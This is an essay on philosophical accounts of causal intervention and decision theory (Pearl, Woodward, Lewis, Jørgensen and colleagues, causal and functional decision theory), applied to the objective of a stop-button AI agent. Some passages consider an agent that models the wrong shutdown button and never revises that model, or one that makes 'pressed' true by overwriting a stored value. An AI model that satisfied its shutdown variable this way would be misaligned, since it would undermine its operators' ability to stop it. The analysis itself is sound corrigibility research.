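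Sometimes do(x) is only a step in a calculation. Researchers can use do(tar) to derive the effect of smoking on cancer, although nobody can directly set the amount of tar in a smoker's lungs, and do(tar) drops out before the end. Pearl compares this to using complex numbers to prove facts about real ones. The derivation also allows an indirect test, because the model predicts from observational data what would happen if researchers randomised smoking. If the experiment gave a different result, they would have to reject the model, and its claims about tar would lose their support. Pearl concludes that only people who design experiments need to care whether a variable can be manipulated.

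The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* calls this a "setting" conception of intervention, because it doesn't require that anything could do the setting. One difficulty is that it allows interventions that make no sense. A modeller can write an equation relating the kind of animal to whether it is warm-blooded, with "kitten" and "lizard" as the possible kinds, and then set the variable to "lizard" for a kitten. The equation gives the result "cold-blooded", but nobody has a coherent idea of what it would be to change a kitten into a lizard.

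A model of the whole universe is a harder case. Pearl wrote that in such a model "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since nothing outside it is left to intervene. The philosopher Alexander Reutlinger disagrees, arguing that we can still imagine a different state of the universe and use the laws of nature to work out what would follow. Reutlinger seems right if an intervention is only an operation on equations, whereas Pearl's remark makes sense only if something outside the model must also be able, in principle, to carry it out. This matters for an agent with a detailed model of its button, its operators and the building around them, because a more inclusive model leaves less outside it that could press the button.

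### A possible process that meets four conditions

The philosopher James Woodward's 2003 account requires something that could carry out the intervention. It need not be a person, and a person acting freely is not enough. For example, a fall in air pressure moves the needle of a barometer and also brings a storm. If someone watches the air pressure and moves the needle to match, the needle still predicts the storm without causing it. Similarly, a doctor who gives patients a useless drug may see them recover because of the placebo effect.

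To rule out such cases, Woodward says when a process I counts as an intervention on X with respect to an outcome Y:

1. I alone determines X, which no longer depends on its usual causes.
2. I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
3. I has no cause that also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

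The useless drug fails the second condition, and the person watching the air pressure fails the third. A natural event can meet all four. The conditions are about causes, so they cannot explain causation to someone who has no concept of it. But this circularity does no damage, because none of the conditions specifies whether X affects Y, and an experimenter can check them before finding out.

Some experiments are useful even though they don't meet the first condition. For example, researchers may give people random amounts of money on top of their wages, so income still depends partly on its usual causes. Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines have studied what researchers can learn from such "soft" interventions.

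The moon is a difficult case for Woodward. Its gravity causes the tides, but changing its pull on the earth would mean moving it, and another body massive enough to do that would probably pull on the sea as well. That would violate the second condition, and every physical process may have this problem. Woodward answers that we can use Newton's theory to work out what the tides would do if only the moon's pull changed, and that this is enough for the intervention to count as possible. No theory lets us work out what would happen if a kitten were turned into a lizard.

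This saves the claim about the tides, but it weakens "possible" considerably, because an intervention no longer has to be something that could physically happen. The remaining difference from Pearl is that Woodward wants a well-established theory of the world to support the answer, while Pearl needs only a model.

### A small break in the laws of nature

David Lewis approached the question through statements about what would have happened if things had been different. Suppose the world is deterministic and the button was up at noon. It could have been down only if the past had been different or something had broken the laws of nature. Lewis judged what would have happened by the possible worlds most similar to ours, and in 1979 he proposed a ranking of the criteria for similarity. It matters most to avoid large and widespread violations of our laws, then to match actual history exactly over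 as large a region as possible, and then to avoid small local violations.

The most similar world in which the button is down usually matches ours until just before noon. Then a small "miracle" occurs, such as a few nerve cells firing in violation of our laws of nature, and a finger presses the button. After that the laws hold again. As the encyclopedia points out, this resembles an intervention, because both change an event without changing the earlier events that would normally cause it.

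Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, rejects the miracle. Dorr's example is someone who did not blink at a certain moment, and three principles that all seem true:

- If they had blinked, the distant past would have been the same.
- If they had blinked, the laws of nature would still have held.
- If they had blinked, anything that follows from what would then have been true would also have been true.

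In a deterministic world, the distant past and the laws together imply everything that happens, including that this person did not blink. The three principles therefore imply that if this person had blinked, they would not have blinked. One way out is to accept that in a deterministic world nothing could sensibly have gone otherwise. Dorr finds this implausible, since we reason well about which dominoes would have fallen in simple deterministic worlds. Dorr also defends the third principle on the ground that the argument needs only a weak version of it.

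That leaves the past and the laws. Lewis gives up the laws, so if the person had blinked, one of them would have been false. Dorr instead gives up the past, which would have been different arbitrarily far back, though not necessarily by much.

For Dorr, a different past need not bring different reasons with it. Someone at a tenth-floor window can say "if I had jumped, I would have died" and, in another conversation, "if I had jumped, it would have been because someone had put up a net". Dorr's claim is about statements of the first kind, in which no net appears.

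Lewis's account has a separate problem when the condition already holds. In an example from the encyclopedia, Y is 3 only if X is exactly 1.5, and X is in fact 1.5. Lewis's account counts the statement "if X were between 1 and 3, Y would be 3" as true, because X is already in that range in the actual world and no world is more similar to ours. But setting X to 2 would give a different Y. An interventionist calls the statement false, because Y would have to be 3 for every way of making X fall between 1 and 3. Similarly, in the cholesterol example, a patient with high HDL and low LDL already has a medium total and a risk of 10%, but that doesn't mean every drug that produces a medium total will produce that risk.

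### What do(pressed) would then be about

None of these works discusses an agent with a stop button, so what they imply for E[U | do(pressed)] is an inference.

If an intervention is a treatment that someone could apply, the objective refers to a particular way of pressing the button, and its designer has to specify which. In the earlier cases of the slipped finger and the hidden spring, suppose that a plan is worth 8 after the slip but only 2 after the spring, because an engineer takes the system apart after finding the spring. E[U | do(pressed)] is then 8 or 2, or something in between if the designer assigns probabilities to the two cases. The signal reaches the agent either way, so "pressed" can be precise enough to predict the signal but too vague to predict the utility. An operator's own decision to press is like the student's decision to study. Someone could force the operator to press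 the button, but that would be a different event from the operator deciding to press it.

On Pearl's account, the objective concerns what the model predicts after its rule for the button is deleted, and nothing in the world has to correspond to that deletion. The prediction can still be right or wrong. Technicians could test it by pressing the button at random times, provided their presence didn't affect what happened next. But the prediction doesn't cover what happens when operators press the button for their own reasons, which is the case the designers care about most.

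Woodward's conditions exclude the ordinary press too. An operator who wants the agent to stop will press the button and may also treat the agent differently afterwards, which violates the third condition. A technician can avoid this by clamping the button up or down according to a coin toss. If the technician only adds a few random presses and leaves the operator free to press as well, the intervention is soft. Even the clamp may violate the second condition, because people who see it may react to it rather than to the button. This is hard to avoid when the utility function covers much of the world, because almost anything that moves the button has other consequences. Woodward could appeal to theory, as with the moon, but no theory predicts people's reactions to a button that went down for no reason as reliably as Newton's predicts the tides.

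On Lewis's account, the agent would plan for the world most similar to ours in which the button is down. In the earlier example, the button goes down without a miracle with probability 0.099, usually because the human wants a stop. With the remaining probability of 0.901, a miracle pushes it down. The miracle could happen in the operator's brain, in a finger or in the spring, depending on which world is most similar to ours, and the designers may have intended something else. A miracle in the brain could leave the operator convinced that they had meant to press the button.

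If Dorr is right, the imagined press breaks no law and follows from a slightly different past. It then has ordinary physical causes, so the agent is planning for a button that something else sets, rather than one that nothing sets. The designers still have to specify what sets it.

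## Which actions in the world count as a given intervention

Under any account of intervention, someone still has to decide whether a particular act, such as bridging the contacts behind the stop button, counts as do(pressed). Scientists usually decide this by common sense. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) show in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that no experiment can refute a causal model under the rule that seems most natural.

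### Actions, representation, model and interpretation

Their analysis starts with a set of actions, which are things someone can do in the world, including leaving everything alone. Each action leads to a probability distribution over raw measurements, such as the pixels of a camera image. A representation turns these measurements into the quantities of interest, such as whether the button in the image is down. A causal model has one variable for each quantity and predicts a distribution for every intervention.

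The fourth ingredient is an interpretation, a rule for deciding which actions count as which interventions. An action may count as one intervention, several or none, and doing nothing never counts as an intervention. A model is valid under an interpretation if its predictions are correct for every action that counts as an intervention. If a prediction fails, the model or the interpretation may be wrong.

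### Omar's three attempts

Jørgensen and colleagues introduce the problem with a dialogue. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B. Both average 0, A has a variance of 1, B has a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1. Omar is sure that they have no hidden common cause, but the data fit two models equally well:

- A causes B, with B = A + noise of variance 1
- B causes A, with A = B/2 + noise of variance 1/2

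Sofia is certain that A causes B and proposes do(B = 5) as a test. If she is right, A will keep its average of 0 and variance of 1. The rival model predicts that A's average will move to 2.5 and its variance will fall to 1/2.

On Omar's first attempt, A has mean 2 and variance 4, B has mean 0 and variance 7, and their covariance is 3. Sofia points out that B is not fixed at 5 and asks him to try again. On the second attempt, B is always 5, but A is always 1, which is not what she predicted. Omar wonders whether this means that A does not cause B. Sofia says that he also intervened on A, and that he must leave its distribution unchanged. On the third attempt, B is always 5 and A has its usual distribution, and Sofia says this is what she predicted.

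The result could hardly have been different, because Sofia's instruction already contained her prediction. If Omar sets B to 5 without changing the distribution of A, he will find B at 5 and the distribution of A unchanged, whichever variable causes the other. Someone who thinks that B causes A could do the same. They would reject the third attempt, arguing that Omar must have held A in place, and wait for an action after which A averages 2.5. Both sides would then have predicted correctly every time.

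The interpretation behind Sofia's replies copies what do(B = 5) does inside the model. An action counts as an intervention if it meets three conditions:

1. It gives the chosen variables the behaviour that the intervention specifies.
2. It leaves every other variable depending on its direct causes as the model says.
3. It creates no dependence between variables that the graph rules out.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that an action meets these conditions exactly when its result matches the model's prediction. An action whose result contradicts the prediction therefore never counts as a test of the model. Under this circular interpretation, every model that fits the observational data is also valid for interventions, regardless of the direction of its arrows.

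Sofia's objection would have been fair if she had known how Omar carried out his second attempt. If he had turned a dial connected to A, she could have rejected the attempt without looking at the results. But in the formal analysis an action is only a label with a distribution attached, so she can judge the attempt only by that distribution. The circularity is therefore a problem for people who judge an experiment only by its results. Jørgensen and colleagues accept that human intuition is sometimes good enough for useful causal modelling, but they doubt that scientists in newer fields share a view of what counts as a proper intervention.

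### Four requirements that force the circle

A better rule might seem easy to find. Jørgensen and colleagues list four requirements that look reasonable:

- D1: If an action produces exactly what the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- D2: No action counts as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
- D3: Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the modeller is considering.
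- D4: An action that creates a dependence which the graph rules out does not count as an intervention.

Any interpretation that meets all four is the circular one. To see why, suppose that an action counts as some intervention d. By D4, its result fits the graph. We can then construct an intervention b that predicts exactly this result, by working out how each variable now depends on its direct causes and making that its new rule. Now add b to the interventions under consideration. By D1 the action counts as b, and by D3 it still counts as d. By D2, b and d must then predict the same result, so d correctly predicts what the action did. An action can therefore count as d only if the prediction for d comes true. (The proof sets aside actions that change nothing in the measured distribution.)

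In Omar's second attempt, b is do(A = 1, B = 5). The attempt counts as b by D1, so by D2 it cannot also count as do(B = 5), and Sofia wins the argument. Omar can use the attempt against her only if he gives up one of the requirements.

### Interpretations under which a model can fail

One solution is to give up D2. Under this single-variable interpretation, an action counts as do(B = 5) if B is now 5, the model's usual rule for B doesn't explain this, and D4 holds, regardless of what happened to A. Omar's second attempt then counts as do(B = 5), as do(A = 1), and as both together. Sofia's prediction for do(B = 5) fails, which refutes her model even if A does cause B. The drawback is that a single clumsy action that changes two things can refute a good model.

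Another option is to give up D1. The "perfect" interpretation considers only interventions that cut a variable off from its direct causes completely. It treats a variable as untouched if it has no causes in the model and keeps its usual distribution, or if it has causes and still varies with them. Omar's second attempt then counts only as do(A = 1, B = 5), as Sofia says. His first attempt, however, counts as an intervention that gives A an average of 2 and a variance of 4. Her model predicts that B will then also average 2, but B averaged 0. Under the circular interpretation, she could have explained this by saying that Omar had also altered how B depends on A.

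The definitions give these verdicts on Omar's last two attempts:

| Interpretation | Gives up | Second attempt, if the model says A causes B | Third attempt, if the model says B causes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | Nothing | Counts as setting both; model survives | Counts as setting both; model survives |
| Single-variable | D2 | Counts as do(B = 5), among others; model fails | Counts as do(B = 5); model fails |
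| Perfect | D1 | Counts as setting both; model survives | Counts as setting both; model survives |

In the bottom right entry, Omar fixed B and A did not respond. Most people would take this as evidence that B does not cause A. But under the perfect interpretation, he must also have cut A off from B, because A no longer varies with B. The single-variable interpretation gives the natural result here, but it is too strict for the second attempt.

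The perfect interpretation works best in the total cholesterol example. In a simplified version, LDL and HDL both average 0, and a heart disease score equals 2 × LDL − HDL plus noise. A model that contains only total cholesterol fits the observed data if it predicts that the score rises by half a unit for each unit of cholesterol. A treatment that raises LDL by one unit raises the total by one and the score by two, so the model fails. The researcher can discover this without knowing that two kinds of cholesterol exist. Under the circular interpretation, the same researcher would accept only treatments that raise LDL and HDL equally, and the model would never fail. Jørgensen and colleagues also show that, under the single-variable interpretation, neither direction of the arrow between total cholesterol and the heart disease score gives a valid model.

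A model can also pass several tests and then fail on a new action. In one example, a model in which A causes B correctly predicts the results of two actions. The first raises the average of A by 1, which raises the average of B by 1/2. The second changes only B. A third action raises both averages by 1. Under both non-circular interpretations, it counts as the same intervention on A as the first action, so the model wrongly predicts that the average of B will rise by 1/2 again. To know that a model is valid, a researcher has to assume something about every possible action, including untried ones.

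A third interpretation depends on what people did as well as on the results. Jørgensen and colleagues describe a study that pays sedentary people to smoke a pack of cigarettes over a week, to see how this affects their hearts. If the participants also start to exercise hard to protect themselves, the study no longer measures the effect of smoking. The study can't require them to change nothing except smoking, since smokers also take breaks and carry lighters. But the simplest way to take up smoking doesn't include hard exercise. The third interpretation therefore keeps only the simplest of the actions that count as a given intervention under the single-variable interpretation. It can violate both D1 and D2.

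The result depends on what "simplest" means. Suppose there are six places to stand, numbered 1 to 6, with the first three on the left. The odd-numbered places give a reward and the even-numbered ones a penalty. A model that contains only "left" and "right" predicts a reward on the left with probability 2/3. If the simplest way to go left is the least specific one, a person picks one of the three places at random and the model is correct. If it is the shortest walk, the person always goes to place 2, which is one step closer than the others, and always gets the penalty. The modeller has to take the measure of simplicity from outside the model, or the reasoning becomes circular again. This resembles Lewis's problem of deciding which possible world is most similar to ours.

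Giving up one of the other requirements achieves less. An interpretation that violates only D4 can refute models whose graphs leave out some arrows, but never a model with an arrow between every pair of variables. Jørgensen and colleagues construct an interpretation that violates only D3, but don't expect it to be useful.

### Stating which acts are allowed

A modeller can avoid some of this by saying in advance which physical acts carry out which interventions. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a room with two light bulbs and a window. Each bulb is on with probability 1/2, daylight comes through the window with probability 1/2, and any one of the three is enough to light the room. Someone could carry out do(bulb 1 = off) by flipping the switch or removing the bulb.

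They then suppose that nobody can reach the switch, that the room has no curtains, and that the only possible acts are removing the first bulb, the second or both. The model allows only these interventions and doing nothing. It predicts light with probability 7/8 if nobody does anything, 3/4 with one bulb gone and 1/2 with both gone. It contains no do(bulb 1 = on) or do(room = dark), because nobody could carry them out. The restriction also prevents possible confusion between removing one bulb and using a switch that controls both, which would be a different intervention.

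Their main result concerns a detailed model and a coarse model of the same system. They call the coarse model an exact transformation of the detailed one if a map from detailed interventions to coarse ones meets three conditions. Both models must predict the same results for corresponding interventions. Each coarse intervention must have at least one detailed counterpart. The map must also preserve order, so that if someone can add one detailed intervention to another without undoing anything, the same holds for their coarse counterparts.

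The last condition rules out a mismatch that can occur even when the two models' predictions match perfectly. Suppose a detailed model has one quantity that is always 1 and another that varies, while the coarse model has only their sum. Setting the second quantity to 0 makes the sum 1, and setting the first to 0 as well makes the sum 0. In the detailed model the second step adds to the first, but in the coarse model do(sum = 0) conflicts with do(sum = 1).

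Total cholesterol is not an exact transformation of LDL and HDL because the two have opposite effects on the heart. But Rubenstein and colleagues prove that when each of many causes in a linear model has the same total effect on the outcomes, a coarse model can replace the causes with their average and the outcomes with their average.

The second condition looks useful for the stop button, because it would not allow do(pressed) in a coarse model unless some intervention in a more detailed model corresponded to it. However, the formal map runs only from one model to another. Rubenstein and colleagues assume that physical acts already correspond to interventions in the detailed model, which they call being "rooted in reality". Determining which acts count as interventions in the detailed model requires another map, from a still more detailed model. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore say that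 causal abstraction, the study of such maps, "rests on an infinite regress". The earlier paper by Rubenstein and colleagues, which shares an author, Weichwald, with the later one, already alludes to this regress.

They say that Woodward's definition of an intervention has a similar problem. An experimenter who checks that a treatment affects the outcome only through X relies on other causal knowledge, which somebody must also have tested.

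The regress can stop where nobody disputes what an intervention is. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of artificial neural networks, where a programmer can set a neuron's activation directly and the wiring supplies the causal graph. But even there, a map to a coarser model means little without limits on which maps are allowed. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), if any map were allowed, every network would count as implementing every algorithm, as long as the network gives the right outputs, is large enough and loses roughly no information between layers. In the experiments of *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), with flexible enough maps, researchers could even map algorithms onto networks that could not do the task.

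### Actions as changes to the physical world

An AI agent that learns by acting has no human expert to tell it which of its movements are interventions. Taco Cohen (2022), in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, sketches an approach for this case that starts from physical states. An action, such as a robot running a program that moves its arm, turns each possible state of the world into another state. The agent's model has simpler states and simpler versions of the same actions. The model is grounded if, for every action and every physical state s,

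description of (s after the action) = model's version of the action applied to (description of s)

and a similar equation holds for whatever process the action sets up.

Cohen's example is a robot with a camera that rearranges a row of dominoes, pushes one and waits for the rest to fall. Suppose the robot removes the third domino, and its model contains a corresponding action that deletes domino 3 and leaves the others standing. If the gripper also knocks over domino 5, the description of the real row no longer matches the model, and the equation fails. Unlike Sofia, the robot can't then claim that it must have performed some other action, because the model's action corresponds to a particular program for the arm, whatever the result.

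For Cohen, a mechanism is a way of predicting one variable from others that still works after many different actions. "Domino 4 falls if domino 3 falls" remains true if the robot removes domino 1 or pushes a different domino from the same side, but a barrier between 3 and 4 makes it false. An action counts as a clean intervention if it breaks exactly one mechanism and replaces it with a new one. Strictly speaking, this change happens in the agent's model and not in the world, because the physical state of the row of dominoes is not itself divided into variables.

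Cohen says that defining interventions this way removes all ambiguity of the kind in the cholesterol example, although it is impractical for most science. That seems right as a matter of definition, but the equation refers to the true physical state, not to what the robot's camera shows. A photograph placed in front of the camera could make every prediction seem to come true while the dominoes lie on the floor.

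The approach also leaves open how to treat actions that no program could carry out, such as removing the moon. Cohen thinks it is unclear which of these "virtual actions" a model should include, and mentions the view that only physically possible ones matter. A person or a robot arm can press a stop button, so do(pressed) can correspond to a real action. If the designer specifies that nothing causes the press, it becomes a virtual action that may not be physically possible.

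### The wrong button

None of these papers discusses a stop-button agent, so applying them to one is an inference. Suppose the designers intend the agent's variable "pressed" to stand for a red button in the control room, but it actually stands for a maintenance button on the agent's casing. The agent's model predicts that a signal will arrive with probability 0.99 after do(pressed). A technician pushes the red button, which is on a separate circuit, and no signal arrives.

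If nothing fixes which actions count as do(pressed), the agent can treat this as Sofia treated Omar's second attempt, by supposing that the technician also cut the wire or that the action was not a press at all. However many times the technician pushes the red button, the agent has no reason to revise its model. No observation can show the agent that it has the wrong button in mind, so when it plans under do(pressed), it will keep planning about the maintenance button.

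The designers could instead specify that a technician pushing the red button at a randomly chosen time counts as do(pressed). Under the agent's model, each missing signal would then have a probability of 1%, and two in a row a probability of one in ten thousand. The rule has to name the red button because pushing it doesn't change the agent's variable, so a rule that counted "any action that sets the variable to pressed" would not cover it.

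Ordinary presses can't replace such tests, because they happen with all the usual mechanisms in place and so don't count as interventions. We can use a long record of them to check whether the agent has estimated correctly how often people press the button, but not to test any prediction about do(pressed).

Common sense usually settles which button is meant when people work together, but Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that it will when one of the parties is a machine. They describe language models that propose experiments for human scientists to carry out and then judge whether the results refute a causal model. The scientists and the language models may have different ideas of what it means to intervene on B only. The same difficulty arises when the language model itself is being studied. Developers could try to make a model more honest with human feedback or with a written set of principles,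 and there is no established practice for deciding whether these are two versions of one intervention.

The simplest action that sets a variable can depend on who is acting. The simplest way for a person to get the stop button down is to push it with a finger, but for a program with access to its own memory, the simplest way to make "pressed" true may be to overwrite one stored value. A designer who uses simplicity to decide which action counts as the intervention therefore has to specify whose actions count and how to measure their complexity.

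## The agent's own choice as a variable that nothing sets

The agent's own action is the variable that decision theorists most often cut off from its causes. In causal decision theory, an agent compares its options by setting its action to each one in turn and working out what would follow. Cheryl did this when she treated eating a banana as an intervention, although a potassium deficiency was making her eat it. Some stop-button designs treat the button the same way.

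The Alignment Forum post *Causal decision theories* illustrates the method with Lee Harvey Oswald. To work out what would have happened if Oswald had not shot Kennedy, we change his decision and nothing before it. Nothing in his brain corresponds to that change. Neurons or transistors produce a decision through a physical process, and the calculation removes that process but keeps an output.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that evaluating actions by causal intervention requires a causal graph with a single variable for the action, whereas an accurate description of a computer contains many transistors and no such variable. We can usually group parts of the computer together as "the action", but this loses information. For example, if some choices take more computation than others and the agent can overheat, a model without transistors may leave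 out the heat. A deterministic program will also choose exactly one action, so it is unclear what world we should imagine when we ask what would happen if it chose another.

Conditioning on the action has its own problems. If an agent can predict its own choice with certainty, every other action has probability zero, and probabilities conditional on those actions are undefined. Adding a little randomness to the choice doesn't help much. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that will take the best action only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. When it conditions on taking that action, it infers that it has been damaged and would pay a large sum to have itself reset.

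Reinforcement learning usually leaves the agent out of the model. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains that an action in this setting is a label that selects one distribution over outcomes from a family, rather than a random variable. AIXI, the ideal reinforcement learner mentioned earlier, works this way. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons.

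They also study a variant, joint AIXI, which predicts its own actions by the same rules as its observations, so each action counts as evidence about the world. They prove that for some sequences of actions it never settles on the right prediction, even in a world where the reward simply equals the latest action. An adversary chooses those actions in the proof, and joint AIXI might never choose them itself. A variant whose probabilities for the next symbol always add up to 1 does learn every deterministic environment.

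### A bet on the distant past

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed tests causal decision theory with a pair of bets. Suzie, who is certain that the world is deterministic, must take one of them. Both are bets that P is true, where P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the laws of nature, determined that she would now take Bet 2.

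| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suzie cannot affect the distant past, so causal decision theory uses the same probability q for P whichever bet it evaluates. The expected values are

- Bet 1: 10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1
- Bet 2: q − 10(1 − q) = 11q − 10

Bet 1 is $9 better for every value of q. But P is true if she takes Bet 2 and false if she takes Bet 1, so she knows in advance that Bet 1 will lose $1 and Bet 2 will win $1. A bookmaker could repeat the offer for as long as she followed the theory.

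Bet 1 looks good because of the $10 prize, which Suzie would get only if the past had determined her to take Bet 2 and she took Bet 1 anyway. On Lewis's account, that would require a small miracle. Ahmed concludes that taking Bet 1 amounts to betting $1 at ten to one that a law of nature is about to fail, although Suzie is certain that none will.

Ahmed argues that causal decision theory doesn't let Suzie cross out the two impossible outcomes, which would leave a choice between losing $1 and winning $1. The theory judges each bet by what would happen if she took it, and P would be just as likely whichever bet she took. Her choice might still affect the past if a cause is anything an agent can use as a means to bring about something else, but Ahmed doubts that a theory on which all our actions influence their own remote causes is still about causation.

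The problem remains even if we deny that Suzie is free in a deterministic world, since laws that involve chance cause the same trouble. Suppose that a past state Q has a probability of 20% given that she takes option 1 and 80% given that she takes option 2. Option 1 pays $3 if Q holds and loses $1 if not, while option 2 pays $1 if Q holds and loses $3 if not. Under causal decision theory, option 1 is better by $2 whether or not Q holds. But people who take option 1 lose 20 cents on average, while people who take option 2 win 20 cents on average.

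Wolfgang Schwarz explains in *Decision-making under determinism* that Suzie controls neither the past nor the laws, but cannot hold both fixed while varying her choice, as in Dorr's example of the blink. Defenders of causal decision theory therefore have to give something up. If they follow Dorr, they let the past vary, so that P would be false if she took Bet 1. *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* notes that a theory based on such counterfactuals recommends Bet 2. Ahmed objects that this is no longer a causal theory, because the dependence of the past on her choice is not causal.

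*Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, by Timothy Williamson and Alexander Sandgren, attributes the problem to the standard account of counterfactuals, on which the laws of nature would have been different if an agent whose action was determined had done otherwise. It proposes either adding impossible worlds to those the account considers or describing the bets with terms that refer to the same thing in every possible world.

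A good repair also has to handle Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take a second box containing $1,000. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, because the million is already either in the closed box or not. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga describes wanting to take both boxes and to affirm a deterministic theory when confident that it is true. Many existing decision theories cannot require both choices. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment proposes a theory intended to get both kinds of case right. It evaluates an option at possible worlds that match ours in everything the decision doesn't causally affect.

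Philosophers have not agreed on a fix, but the problem fairly clearly arises because causal decision theory ignores what causes the action. This is harmless in most decisions because nothing of value depends on those causes, but Suzie's payoff depends on them directly. By the same reasoning, do(pressed) should be safest where the utility function does not depend on why the button went down.

### Setting the output of a function

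Functional decision theory moves the intervention from the action to the procedure that produces it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who developed the theory, represent an agent's decision procedure as a mathematical function, and ask what would happen if that function had a different output. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, compares the formulas. With δ for the function, s for a state of the world, V for utility and ‖ for "on the supposition that", they are

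- causal: the sum over s of P(s ‖ the agent does a) · V(a, s)
- functional: the sum over s of P(s ‖ δ ranks a highest) · V(a, s)

Causal and functional decision theory disagree about a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical deterministic programs. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the other program cooperates. A causal decision theorist holds p fixed and expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so defecting looks better whatever p is. In functional decision theory, both programs compute the same function, so changing its output changes both actions, which makes cooperating worth 2 and defecting worth 1.

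No physical mechanism could carry out this intervention. An engineer can replace the agent's program, and a faulty chip can give the wrong answer, but the original function's output stays the same, just as 2 + 2 is still 4 when a broken calculator shows 5. Philosophers call a supposition that could not be true a counterpossible.

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) tries to make sense of such suppositions. It works with updateless decision theory, an earlier theory that also changes the output of the agent's algorithm. The first attempt adds a variable for the algorithm to the causal graph, with arrows to every action the algorithm determines. To evaluate an option, the agent sets this variable and follows the arrows.

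But somebody has to draw that graph, and they may not recognise the same algorithm in a different programming language. Exact copies are the easiest case. An opponent might copy the agent 80% of the time and do the opposite otherwise, so the graph would need arrows to the opponent's action from both the algorithm and a source of randomness. It is also unclear which other mathematical facts should change when the algorithm's output does. For example, another agent may act on a rough model of this one without containing its algorithm.

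The second attempt replaces the graph with a search for proofs. The environment is a program, E, that contains the agent's program, A. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the possible actions and looks for a proof that if A returns that action, E returns that outcome. It recommends the first action for which it finds a proof. Against an identical program, it finds no proof that either action gives 3. It then finds a proof that cooperating gives 2, and recommends cooperating.

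The search can recommend the wrong action when it evaluates a different agent. Suppose that the actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes 3, 2 and 1, and that the agent's program always returns Low. One can then prove that the program doesn't return Med. In classical logic a false statement implies everything, so one can also prove that if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3. If the search checks Med before High, it recommends Med, which actually leads to outcome 2.

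This doesn't happen when the agent runs the search procedure itself. If there were a proof that the agent would not take some action, there would also be a proof that this action leads to the best outcome. The procedure would then have to choose that action, which would contradict the first proof, or another action that provably does as well. So either the agent gets the best outcome, or there is no action it provably won't take, and the proofs it finds are genuine. Soares and Fallenstein still find the failure for other agents troubling. The search also needs an impossible computer that can determine when no proof exists, and it can't handle outcomes that are only probable.

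Kocurek questions whether the theory needs impossible suppositions. "The agent's decision algorithm" can mean whichever algorithm the agent happens to use, just as "the president" can mean whoever holds the office. Then we only have to suppose that the agent uses a different algorithm, which is possible. Kocurek thinks this is enough to get the answers that defenders of the theory want in the standard cases, including taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. The supposition becomes impossible only if the agent is certain which function it uses and would remain certain whatever the output. Few people are in this position, but an AI system that can read its own source code might be.

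For such agents, Kocurek suggests that supposing the impossible means temporarily changing what some of our words mean and then reasoning as usual. This also answers Schwarz's worry that probabilities might stop obeying the usual rules when we suppose a contradiction. The agent's "not" may behave oddly under the supposition, but the rules are stated using the theorist's "not", which keeps its ordinary meaning. Kocurek admits that this is not a complete theory, because which changes of meaning are reasonable depends on context.

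The possible version also brings back the question of whether one of two identical programs would have used a different algorithm if the other had. It would have if the manufacturer had shipped both machines with that algorithm, but not if someone had tampered with only one. The defender of functional decision theory needs the first case. As with the slipped finger and the hidden spring, someone has to specify how the change came about.

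### Models that learn from their own guesses

Machine learning models can form false beliefs when they don't cut their actions off from the actions' modelled causes. A sequence model, such as a language model, learns to predict the next item in a sequence, and it can act by choosing what it predicts an expert would do. Ortega and colleagues, at DeepMind, give the example of two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The records don't include what the expert knew, so they show only that the box the expert opens always contains the prize.

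When the model acts, it picks a box at random, conditions on its own choice and becomes certain that it will find the prize. The correct probability is 1/2, which the model would get by treating its choice as an intervention. Suzie went wrong by cutting the link between her choice and the past, which really did determine what she chose. This model makes the opposite mistake of keeping a link between its choice and the prize, even though the position of the prize had no influence on the model.

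Ortega and colleagues also simulate a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. The expert picks the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with 0.1. These numbers determine how confident a model should become that the first arm it pulls is the best.

| | Conditioning on its choice | Treating its choice as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
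| Before choosing | 20% | 20% |
| After choosing, before the result | 60% | 20% |
| After a win | 82% | 43% |
| After a loss | 33% | 8% |

With conditioning, a loss still leaves the model more confident in the arm than it was at the start. In one run of 20 rounds, such a model pulled the same wrong arm 19 times, never pulled the best arm, and won only 5 times. In all three runs with interventions, the model ended up mostly pulling the best arm.

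In a language model, this can turn a guess into a confident error. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that guesses "Maxwell" when asked who wrote a research paper. The model then processes its own sentence as if someone who knew the answer had written it, and continues as though Maxwell were the author.

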